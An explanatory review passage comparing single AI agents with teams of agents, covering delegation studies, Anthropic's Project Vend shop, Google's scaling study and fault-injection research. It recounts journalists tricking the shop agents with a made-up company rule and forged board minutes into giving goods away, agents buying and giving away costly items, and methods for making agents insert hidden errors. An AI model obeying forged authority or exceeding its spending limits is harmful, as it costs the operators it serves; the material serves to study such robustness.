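Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested this more directly. They had an agent build whole programs, either alone or with the option to delegate to as many as 20 others, and scored the programs on hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, delegation raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

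The gain was larger on some hard tasks, but it did not always require a team. In a task called atlas, agents rebuild a database tool with access to a copy of the original that they can run but whose code they cannot read. A single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol stopped when it passed 47 per cent of the tests, while a team reached 77 per cent. When Lyu and colleagues added a short instruction to try out the original's features thoroughly before writing any code, the single agent reached 75 per cent. Most of the team's advantage on atlas therefore seems to have come from more checking. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model, passed 88 per cent on its own, and a team added only 2 points.

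Lyu and colleagues also tested whether an empty context window helps. They had agents work on three hard tasks until a long time limit ran out. They compared an agent that kept resuming one long conversation with a series of fresh agents, each taking over the code from the one before. The fresh agents made faster early progress on all three tasks and, with the newer model, finished clearly ahead on one. So a single agent can get some of the benefit of separate windows by restarting with an empty one from time to time.

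Organisation may still have made some difference. In the long runs, the teams eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost, except where their code broke. Their clearest lead was on a task where the single agent had put nearly all its code in one file, while the team had divided its code into modules. But these runs covered only three tasks, which Lyu and colleagues chose because a single agent had done badly on them.

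Studies of other kinds of work also provide little evidence that teams outperform single agents on an equal budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams at questions that require combining several facts. *PACE* (2026), which pooled 474 comparisons from eight studies that accounted in some way for extra computation, found teams slightly behind on average. Neither result rules out a gain on broad web searches, but Anthropic has not published the comparison that would settle the question for its own system, between the team and a single agent that gets as many tokens and can start afresh when its context window fills up.

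### A manager for the shopkeeper

Anthropic tested a different use of hierarchy in Project Vend, where one agent supervised another. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers over workplace chat. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked Claudius into giving discounts and free items. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) describes how the company and its partner Andon Labs then added a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius needed Seymour's approval for financial decisions.

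The manager seemed to help. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the shop gave away half as many items. Seymour also turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers.

But it approved more than 800 such requests, about eight times as many as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund usually costs a shop more than a discount does. On a three-dollar item, a 20 per cent discount loses 60 cents, while a full refund loses all three dollars. Anthropic does not say how many refunds there were before, so outsiders cannot tell whether the savings on discounts outweighed the cost of the refunds.

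The two agents also encouraged each other's odd behaviour. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Seymour had been chatting all night, with messages about "eternal transcendence". Better instructions eventually stopped this.

The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suspects this may have happened in spite of Seymour. By then Claudius ran on newer models and had software for tracking customers, a display of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals. Because so much else had changed, the 80 per cent fall in discounts is weak evidence that the manager did much good.

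Anthropic considered one of the most important changes to be making Claudius follow a procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to look up the price and delivery time before answering. Prices went up and delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

Anthropic also added an agent called Clothius, which designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other goods. It was more successful than the manager, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic partly credits the clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

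### The forged board decision

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try to break the shop. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, begins with Claudius working alone on an older model. A colleague of Stern's cited a made-up company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

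Anthropic then supplied a newer model and added Seymour. For a while Claudius refused to lower its prices. Then Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, showed it a forged document identifying the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She also produced forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, and after the two discussed it, Seymour accepted it and everything became free again.

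Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up, making it easier to lose track of its instructions. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions it offers to customers. Neither explanation fully accounts for the failure. Seymour was at the top of the tree, and the forged orders were presented as coming from the people above it. They reached Seymour through the agent it was supposed to supervise, and Stern mentions no check on whether the board existed or had met. If the root of a tree accepts orders relayed by a worker without checking them, anyone who can deceive the worker can take control of the tree.

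### Separate jobs and second opinions

Anthropic says Seymour performed poorly because it shared many of Claudius's "deficiencies and blind spots", since both ran on the same model. The company suspects that training the model to be helpful made it treat customers as a friend would. If Claudius was inclined to grant a refund because a customer seemed upset, Seymour probably was too when Claudius passed on the same story.

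For example, an Anthropic engineer asked the shop to agree to a contract for January onions at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent saw a problem; Seymour praised the idea and proposed terms. They dropped the plan only when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

This is suggestive, but Anthropic did not test it. A manager running on another model might also have missed an obscure law about onions, or accepted forged minutes that it could not check. An experiment could test this by running Seymour on a different company's model and keeping everything else the same.

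Sharing a model does not seem to be a serious problem when agents have different jobs. In Cursor's GPT-5.5 run, the same model did the planning and the work, and the agents still eventually passed every test. A planner decides what to build and a worker builds it, so the planner is useful even if it would have written the same code as the worker. Lin thinks this division helps mainly because it keeps planners' context windows from filling up with details of the code and lets workers devote theirs to one narrow task. Seymour, in contrast, spent much of its time giving a second opinion on decisions Claudius had already considered.

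Cursor also had agents review other agents' work, but it tried to make the reviewers differ from the agents they checked. Some reviewers saw a worker's full record, some saw only its output, and some saw only the code. Cursor also tried reviewers that ran on different models. Lin reports that no single kind of reviewer caught everything and that combining them worked better. He does not publish how many errors each kind caught, so it is unclear whether the different models or the different information helped more. Anthropic's procedure for new products relied entirely on different information. Claudius checked its own quotes and still ran on the same model, but it now had actual prices and delivery times.

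## One agent against four kinds of team: a controlled comparison

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic could tell how much the chain of command had mattered. Researchers at Google tried to isolate its effect by giving the same models, tools and prompts to one agent and to four kinds of team. Their study first appeared in December 2025. The next month, Kim and Liu (2026) summarised it in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* as a test of 180 configurations, each combining a model, a task and a way of organising the agents. The current version of the study has 260 configurations because it adds two tasks, and these additions weakened some of its conclusions.

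### Five designs and six tasks

The original tests used nine models: three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, three of Google's Gemini models (2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. The tests ran each model in five designs.

The single agent worked alone for up to ten steps. The independent team had three agents that never communicated, and the software merged their answers. The "centralised" team was a command tree, in which an orchestrator directed three workers for up to five rounds. The "decentralised" team was a flat structure of three agents that debated for three rounds and then voted. The hybrid team was a command tree whose workers could also send each other some messages.

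Four of the tasks date from the first version. In Finance Agent, agents answer questions that an entry-level analyst might get, and in WorkBench they do office chores such as managing a calendar. In BrowseComp-Plus they find information spread over several websites, and in PlanCraft they craft objects in Minecraft. The two new tasks are SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench, in which they do jobs by typing commands. The table shows the average success rate across models. It omits the hybrid team, which is discussed below.

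| Task | One agent | Independent | Command tree | Flat team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| WorkBench | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| PlanCraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |

Teams clearly outperformed a single agent on only one task, Finance Agent, and did much worse on another, PlanCraft. Across all results, teams averaged 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent, compared with 3.5 per cent worse on the four original tasks. These averages are not much use for choosing a design, since individual results range from 81 per cent better to 70 per cent worse.

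The finance questions divide easily into separate tasks. In one run, one worker read the news, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting in Minecraft does not divide this way, because each step changes the stock of materials that the next step depends on. On PlanCraft, the hybrid team did best of the four but succeeded only 35 per cent of the time.

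*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), which compares agent software with the networks that regulate genes, gives a simple account of this loss. Suppose fixing a bug takes three steps of 100 tokens each, so a single agent uses 300. If three agents take one step each, there are two handovers. Each handover uses 25 tokens for the message and another 20 for the receiver to work out what the message left out, so the total is 390. The extra 90 tokens bring no benefit unless one of the agents can see or do something that the others can't.

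However, the teams did worse on PlanCraft partly because they were forced to divide work that one agent should do. In the Minecraft experiments described earlier, a root agent gave the whole job of mining iron to the one worker that had found some. An orchestrator free to do the same on PlanCraft might have lost much less performance. The researchers also used identical prompts across designs and did not tune them for any model, which is fair but may have left some teams working below their best.

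The web-search result casts some doubt on the idea that teams are naturally good at research. On BrowseComp-Plus, a command tree scored almost exactly the same as a single agent, whereas Anthropic's command tree did far better than a single agent on the company's own test. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's team was strongest on broad searches and each BrowseComp-Plus question has one answer that is hard to find. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's gain would carry over to other searches.

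### Was the computation really equal?

The researchers report that they gave every design the same total reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. They also report a coordination overhead of 58 per cent for independent teams, 263 per cent for flat teams, 285 per cent for command trees and 515 per cent for hybrids. At one point they describe these figures as extra tokens, in which case the budgets can't have been equal.

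The overhead figures match the increase in turns (rounds of reasoning and response) over a single agent. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a command tree took 27.7, which is 285 per cent more. The hybrid took 44.3, or 515 per cent more. So a team could have a high overhead and still stay within the token budget by taking more and shorter turns. With 4,800 tokens, a single agent would have about 670 for each turn and a hybrid team only about 110. This would help to explain why teams do badly when each step needs a lot of thought.

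Other figures in the study suggest that the budgets were not equal after all. The single agent could take at most ten steps. The three workers in a command tree could each take three steps per round for up to five rounds, or 45 steps in total, and the flat team could take 27. The researchers also calculate that a single agent had about 3.1 times as much success per 1,000 tokens as a command tree. The two had nearly the same success rate on the original tasks (46.6 and 46.3 per cent), so with equal budgets this ratio should have been about one.

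If teams did get more computation, their losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because they lost despite having more steps. Their gains on finance questions are less convincing, since a single agent with 45 steps might have read more filings and closed some of the gap.

### More messages and more agents

The researchers also looked for the point at which talking more stops helping, and put it at about 0.39 messages per turn. They fitted a curve to the success rate S of the teams that communicate:

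S = 0.73 + 0.28 ln(c)

Here c is the number of messages per turn. Each further message adds less than the last, but the curve never becomes flat. At 0.5 messages per turn it predicts a success rate of 54 per cent, well above what any design achieved. The supposed limit of 0.39 messages per turn is the average for command trees. Flat teams sent slightly more (0.41) and did slightly better.

Hybrid teams don't show what happens beyond the limit either, because they sent only 0.24 messages per turn. Multiplying messages per turn by the number of turns gives between 10 and 11 messages per task for all three designs. The hybrid differed from the other two in its number of turns, and perhaps in its complexity. The recorded rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashes over who does what, was 12.4 per cent in hybrids, 3.2 per cent in flat teams and 1.8 per cent in command trees.

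Agents in command trees also overlooked established facts least often, 8.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 24.1 per cent in independent teams, where agents could not remind one another.

Larger teams took many more turns. According to another fitted curve, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the turns, and a team of ten would need about 157. The researchers conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning in teams of more than three or four. Their own test of larger teams only partly supports this, since teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving until they had seven agents.

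They also tried command trees that mix strong and weak models. In all three pairings of models from the same company, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse, but only by two to five points on 100 questions, which could easily be luck. This seems to contradict Cursor, which saved a great deal of money with a strong planner and cheap workers, but Cursor's planners had a much bigger project to divide.

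### How errors multiply

Error amplification is how many times more often errors reach the final result in a team than with one agent. In the study, the factor was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for command trees.

Suppose five workers each do one part of a task, each independently makes a mistake with probability 0.1, and any mistake spoils the result. The task fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, which is 4.1 times the failure rate of one worker. If an orchestrator catches 75 per cent of mistakes, each worker's chance of spoiling the result falls to 0.025, and the task fails with probability 1 − 0.975⁵ = 0.12, or 1.2 times the rate of one unchecked worker.

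Banu turns this into a general bound. If each of n independent workers makes a mistake with probability p, the chance that at least one does is at most the sum of their separate chances, np. Dividing by p gives an amplification of at most n. If an orchestrator catches a share d of the mistakes, the bound becomes n(1 − d). For the example, the two bounds are 5 and 1.25, just above the exact values. Banu assumes that the workers' mistakes are independent, but the first bound doesn't need this, because the sum is an upper limit however the mistakes are related.

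The comparison behind the bound is rather unfair to teams, because it sets five workers doing five parts against one worker doing one part. If a single agent did all five parts and was as likely as each worker to get a part wrong, it would also fail 41 per cent of the time, and the amplification would be 1. So the example shows that longer tasks offer more chances to fail and that checking helps, but not that dividing a task among several agents adds errors.

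The study's measured factors, 17.2 and 4.4, cannot be the same quantity, because both exceed the bound of 3 set by its three-agent independent teams. They also cannot be ratios of failure rates. The single agent failed about 53 per cent of the time on the original four tasks, and 17.2 times that would be over 900 per cent. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of the time, 1.2 times as often as the single agent, and command trees failed about as often as the single agent.

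The current version labels the factors "trace-level", meaning that the researchers derived them from records of the agents' work, not the final results. The effects were much smaller in a separate count of factual errors. Independent teams made 4.6 per cent more errors than a single agent, while teams whose members could check one another made 22.7 per cent fewer on average. The trace-level factor by itself was also a weak predictor of whether a team succeeded.

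Banu warns against putting 17.2 and 4.4 into the formula, and claims only that they are consistent with the theory's prediction of more amplification where nobody checks. That claim seems right. The figures do not mean that independent agents give wrong answers 17 times as often. They also concern ordinary mistakes, so we can infer little from them about a team in which one agent is deliberately faulty.

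### Predicting the best design

The researchers wanted a formula that builders could use to choose a design, so they fitted a statistical model that predicts the success rate from the strength of the language model, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination.

Their headline finding is that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. In the formula, the terms that contain the number of agents are

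0.040a − 0.236as

Here a is the number of agents on a logarithmic scale and s is the single agent's score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Adding agents helps when 0.040 − 0.236s is positive, or when s is below 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17. The researchers convert this to a score of about 45 per cent. But the estimate of 0.040 is very uncertain, and its plausible range is −0.074 to 0.155. Across that range, the threshold varies from 0.31 standard deviations below the average score to 0.66 above it.

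The researchers call this their most robust finding because the term for the single agent's score passes two stricter statistical checks, one of which allows for similarity among results from the same task. That term shows only that teams tend to do better on tasks where a single agent also does better. The claim about a threshold depends on the term that combines the score with the number of agents, which passes neither check at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.105 and p = 0.084).

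The raw results from the two new tasks are better evidence. In nine of the 18 combinations of model and task, the single agent scored below 45 per cent, and at least one of the four teams beat it each time. In the other nine, the single agent beat all four teams seven times, tied once and lost once.

The first half of this pattern could easily be luck, because each result rests on only 20 problems and the best of four noisy scores will often beat a fifth. The second half is much harder to explain by luck, since a single agent no better than the teams would come first only about one time in five. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14 of the 20 bugs alone and at most 11 in any team. A strong single agent therefore seems to be a good reason not to build a team, even if 45 per cent is not a precise threshold. Teams may also become less useful as models improve.

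The full formula is a weak predictor of success, accounting for about 37 per cent of the variation on configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler version, using only model strength and the numbers of tools and agents, accounts for 36 per cent. So all the measures of overhead, messages and errors add about one percentage point.

The formula identifies the best design 87 per cent of the time for new combinations of models and designs on tasks already used to fit it. Kim and Liu overstate this result by writing that it applies to unseen tasks, though they acknowledge that the formula has trouble predicting success rates on a new task. When they tried it on three newer models doing web searches, it picked the hybrid team every time, but the hybrid was never the best.

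### A company of agents

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for hierarchy. It organises a team of agents like a company. Three executives, in charge of strategy, technology and operations, decide how to approach a question and which workers it needs. A drafter then writes an answer. The executives can also have a reviewer criticise the draft and a specialist help with the hard parts. Finally, one agent writes the answer in the required form and another checks the format.

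Their flat team used the same roles, but the agents worked as equals and shared everything for up to three rounds. The comparison therefore keeps the model and roles fixed and changes who decides what. The amount of computation also varies, as the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, show.

| Test | One agent | Flat team | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (combining several facts) | 38.0 (2,687 tokens) | 48.4 (25,209) | 57.6 (12,046) |
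| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 50.7 (1,328) | 69.0 (12,700) | 59.5 (5,994) |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 26.6 (425) | 31.1 (13,021) | 63.1 (3,318) |

Wang and colleagues also ran two other models. The hierarchy beat the flat team in seven of the nine comparisons and used 46 to 79 per cent fewer tokens in all nine. Both of its losses were on MuSR.

The hierarchy usually did better than the flat team with less computation, so extra computation can't explain its lead. But it may save computation more because it can leave agents out than because it has a chain of command. The executives can give an easy question to the drafter alone, whereas the flat team always uses all its members. A flat team that could stop as soon as its members agreed might save many of the same tokens.

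The comparison with a single agent is much less fair, because the hierarchy used between 4 and 22 times as many tokens. The single agent's scores on SQuAD 2.0 are also suspiciously low. Some questions in that test have no answer in the text, and the correct response is to decline. The single agent never declined, while the hierarchy did so for between 19 and 37 per cent of these questions in its standard setting. Telling the single agent that it could decline might have closed part of the gap.

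It would probably not have closed the whole gap. With GPT-5 mini, the hierarchy scored 63.4 and the single agent 31.3, a difference of about 32 points. The hierarchy declined 22.6 per cent of the unanswerable questions, so even if every question in the test had been unanswerable, those refusals would explain fewer than 23 of those points.

The scoring method may explain some of the rest. It measures how many words the response shares with the correct answer and penalises extra ones. If the correct answer is one word, a ten-word sentence containing it scores only 0.18 out of 1. A team with an agent dedicated to writing the answer in the required form therefore has an advantage that has little to do with reasoning. The flat team also had such an agent but still scored badly, so perhaps the role helps only when that agent determines the team's final answer.

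### One agent with the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* compared single agents with teams on tasks that require combining facts. It allowed both sides the same number of "thinking" tokens, which a model produces while working towards an answer. Single agents matched or beat teams with two open models, Qwen3 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, and with Google's Gemini 2.5.

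They also offer a theoretical reason, based on the data processing inequality. Under this result, processing information cannot increase what it reveals about something else. If one agent reads a document and sends another a summary, the summary can't reveal more about the right answer than the document did, and it will usually reveal less. An agent that reads the document itself therefore has at least as much information about the answer as one that reads only the summary.

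But a model with a very full context window may overlook information in it that a short summary would have made obvious, and Lyu and colleagues found that fresh agents sometimes made better progress than one that kept adding to a long conversation. The argument also holds only if the single agent can read everything the team reads. On the finance questions, three workers may have found filings that one agent limited to ten steps never opened. This may be why teams did so well there and gained nothing on questions that mostly required thought.

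MuSiQue, one of the tests used for *OrgAgent*, also consists of questions that require combining facts. On this test, the hierarchy beat the single agent by 18 to 21 points but used four to five times as many tokens. The two results are compatible if most of that gain came from the extra tokens. Wang and colleagues could test this by giving their single agent as many tokens as the hierarchy, for instance by having it draft, criticise and revise its answer.

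## Faulty agents and the value of redundancy

Google's researchers measured error amplification in teams whose members were all trying to do the task properly. Other experiments deliberately make one agent faulty and measure how far the team's results fall. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tried this on chains, flat teams and hierarchies, and found that hierarchies lost the least. Their main tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the exact losses probably don't carry over to current teams. The experiment still helps explain what protects a team from a faulty member. The number of agents doing the same job seems to matter more than who gives the orders.

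### Making one agent fail

Huang and colleagues used two methods to make agents faulty. In the first, AutoTransform, a language model reads an agent's role description, identifies the agent's task, lists mistakes that other agents would be unlikely to notice, and rewrites the description to include them. The agent still does its job but makes those mistakes. Researchers cannot control how many it makes. When they asked GPT-3.5 agents to put errors in 20 per cent of their lines of code, the agents put errors in 1.56 per cent on average.

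The second method, AutoInject, alters an agent's messages before they reach the other agents, without changing the agent itself. By default, it alters every message, replacing 20 per cent of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

The researchers applied both methods to six existing systems, making one agent faulty at a time without the other agents knowing. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 judgements about which of two chatbot answers was better. Each task has a score from 0 to 100. Across both models and both methods, hierarchies lost an average of 5.51 points, flat teams 10.54 and chains 23.72.

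Chains running on GPT-4o with a rewritten role lost the most, 37.1 points, about twice their loss with GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues think the stronger model was better at following an instruction to make mistakes and hide them. Programming scores fell by 22.6 points on average and translation scores by only 4.7, because a single error can break a program but rarely ruins a sentence.

### Rank or a second opinion?

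Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the higher agent seeing answers from several agents doing the same sub-task, which gives it a better chance of noticing that one is wrong. This is plausible, but it is an argument for redundancy. If each worker in a command tree does a different part, the root sees only one version of each part.

The programming results for the separate systems, which ran on GPT-3.5 with altered messages, fit this reading.

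| System | Class | Faulty agent | Normal score | Score with faults | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | Engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Chain | Coder | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | Assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | Programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchy | Debater | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchy | Solver | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |

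AgentVerse, a hierarchy, lost the same number of points as MetaGPT, a chain, though MetaGPT started lower and so lost a larger share of its score. Only MAD held up well. Its two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides between them, so when one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. In Self-collaboration, the faulty agent was the only coder, so there was no other version to compare with its code.

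How the systems are classed is also debatable. Camel has a "user" agent that gives instructions to an "assistant", which makes it a very small command tree, but Huang and colleagues count it as flat because messages go both ways. MAD's judge picks an answer but assigns no work. If we class the systems by who gives orders, the ranking looks quite different. A fairer test would compare a tree and a chain that each have two agents on every job.

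Some of the follow-up tests still favour hierarchies by a wide margin. With Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, hierarchies lost 9.2 points when an agent had a rewritten role, while flat teams lost 37.8 and chains 61.9. With altered messages, hierarchies lost 20.5 points, flat teams 40.2 and chains 35.1. So the advantage of hierarchies does not depend on OpenAI's models, although chains did not always lose the most.

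Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, cite a separate fault-injection study in which closed-loop designs, which send work back to an earlier agent for correction, neutralised over 40 per cent of the faults that made linear pipelines collapse. A team can use a closed loop without having a commander.

### When the faulty agent is at the top

In the main experiment, the faulty agent in a hierarchy was always a debater or a solver, never the judge. The 5.51 points therefore measure only how well a hierarchy copes with a faulty subordinate. A faulty judge could discard two good answers, and no later agent would review its decision.

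Huang and colleagues corrupted some agents that hand out work. In Camel, the programming score fell to 25.3 with a faulty user and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, it fell to 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. As one would expect, corrupting the agent that hands out work did more harm in both systems, but the gaps amount to seven or eight problems out of 164 and could be due to chance. Neither system is one of the two hierarchies.

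The closest thing to a test of a faulty root comes from AgentVerse on the arithmetic questions, where the researchers corrupted two agents at once. When they rewrote the agents' roles, the team with a faulty solver and critic got 14 per cent right (seven questions), while the team with a faulty solver and planner got 2 per cent (one question). When they altered messages instead, the same pairs got 14 and 12 per cent, a difference of one question. A faulty planner probably does more damage than a faulty critic, but the researchers did not corrupt the planner alone in these tests.

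A root can also fail without sabotage. *MASLab* (2025) ran AgentVerse on a mathematics test using the small open model Qwen-2.5-14B. In 57 per cent of the wrong outputs, the system had produced no answer because of a formatting error. Some of these errors occur in the recruiting step, where a model must list a set number of agents in a fixed format before work can begin.

### Faults that helped, and two repairs

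Adding errors sometimes improved the results, since an obvious error can prompt a check that the agents would not otherwise have made. In one Camel conversation, the assistant's program already contained a mistake, and AutoInject added another nearby. The user agent noticed the added mistake and asked for a correction, and the assistant fixed both.

Errors that look like ordinary work do more harm. Agents also too readily believed what other agents wrote about their own work. In one case, the other agents caught an error in a piece of code, but accepted the same code when the researchers added a comment claiming that the bug had been corrected.

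Huang and colleagues then tried two repairs on the weaker systems. The "Challenger" adds a line to every agent's role telling it to question what it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects it before passing it on. A rewritten role had lowered Self-collaboration's score from 76.2 to 43.3. The Challenger alone raised it to 70.7, the Inspector to 74.4, and both together to 75.0, which recovers 96.4 per cent of the loss.

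Self-collaboration was still a chain after these repairs, so a chain can be about as robust as a hierarchy if its members check each other. The Challenger also adds little overhead, because it needs no extra agents. However, the Inspector always worked properly in these tests. An inspector that can rewrite every message is another single point of failure, much like the root of a hierarchy.

### A catalogue of ordinary failures

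Most teams fail without anyone sabotaging them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues such failures in MAST, which covers 1,642 traces (full records of what the agents in a team wrote and did) from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2.

Human experts read about 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure, refining the definitions until they mostly agreed on how to apply them. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set, so the shares below rest mainly on a model's judgement. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77.

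The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups. Flaws in the system's design account for 44.2 per cent of the recorded failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3 per cent, and poor checking of the work for 23.5 per cent. Because these are shares of failures, and one trace can contain several, they do not measure how often teams fail.

ChatDev, a system of agents that imitates a software company, provides an example of a design failure. A user asked it for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4". The agents discussed the task but wrote a game that required moves as pairs of coordinates. Each agent had done its part, but the requirement was lost between the request and the code.

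Misalignment between agents can waste information that the team already has. In one trace, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in to an account using an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and did not tell the supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask what had gone wrong and gave up after several failed attempts, though one message from either agent could have saved the task.

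*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of poor checking in a chain of agents that estimated the probability of an event. The early agents passed on evidence with little substance, the later ones did not assess its quality, and the last one gave a confident probability. Adding a checker does not solve this if the check is shallow. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that passed ChatDev's review because it compiled, although it broke when people tried to play by the rules.

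The catalogue is less useful for explaining why teams in particular fail. Its most common failure, at about 16 per cent, is repeating a completed step, which a lone agent can also do. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, applied MAST to agents that diagnose computer outages and found that agents often repeated steps in successful runs too. Some repetition is therefore harmless, and its large share may exaggerate its importance.

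Ishfaq and Melo selected 423 traces labelled as misalignment. In 258 of them, the "team" was one agent that solved mathematics problems and a program that ran its code. None of the eight they sampled from these involved a misunderstanding about what the other member of the team knew. Among 242 other traces from the collection, they found only 39 where one agent had clearly failed to account for another's role or knowledge and a better action was obvious. So the misalignment label often doesn't mean that two reasoning agents misunderstood each other.

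Labels also do not identify the mistake that decided the outcome. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would have made the task succeed. It cites earlier results in which the best methods found the right step about 15 per cent of the time in traces of ten steps, and almost never in traces of about 100. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several model judges the same outputs and correct answers, and the judges' explanations of why the teams had failed differed.

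Repairs to ChatDev had modest results. Cemri and colleagues noticed that the product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the user's requirements, so they changed the role descriptions to let only the superior agent end it. The number of programming tasks completed rose from 8 out of 32 (25.0 per cent) to 11 (34.4 per cent). They also tried a new workflow that kept sending the code back for revision until the technology officer confirmed that it met every review comment, which raised the number to 13 (40.6 per cent). With so few tasks, luck could account for much of the gain.

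### What a majority vote buys

One can also accept that agents will fail and have several do the same job. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least three are wrong, which has the probability

10(0.2³)(0.8²) + 5(0.2⁴)(0.8) + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The error rate falls from 20 per cent to 5.8, at five times the cost.

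Now suppose that on half of all questions the five agents share a single draw, so they are all right or all wrong together. On those questions the vote is no better than one agent. The overall error rate is 0.5 × 5.8 + 0.5 × 20, or 12.9 per cent. If they always share a draw, it is 20 per cent, and four of the five agents are wasted. In general, if agents share a draw on a fraction c of the questions and each is wrong with probability p, the error rate is

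(1 − c) × (error rate of an independent vote) + cp

Adding agents can shrink the first term but does not affect the second. The table gives the error rate for teams of different sizes whose agents are each wrong 20 per cent of the time.

| Agents (and cost) | Always independent | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 20% |
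| 9 | 2.0% | 11.0% | 20% |

With half the draws shared, no number of agents can bring the error rate below 10 per cent. Going from five agents to nine nearly doubles the bill and saves less than two points. Spending the same money on one better model may do more good. (Coordination overhead can make real teams much more expensive than that. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) found that teams used between 4 and 220 times as many input tokens as a single agent.)

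Voting works better when there are many possible answers and the wrong votes are spread among them. If two agents out of five give the right answer and the other three each make a different mistake, the right answer wins with two votes. But this helps only if the failing agents don't choose the same wrong answer.

### How often models make the same mistake

Unfortunately, language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. Across all pairs of models on the smaller leaderboard, when both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, the rate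 was 42 per cent, compared with an expected 13 per cent.

Using a different company's model does surprisingly little to reduce shared errors. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the smaller leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the larger one. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. So if the manager for the shop in Project Vend had run on another company's model, it might still have had many of the same blind spots.

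There are several reasons not to read too much into the 60 per cent figure. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is a weak baseline, and people who get a question wrong probably also agree more often than chance. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the correct one and be marked wrong. The figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, but the value of a vote also depends on how often that happens.

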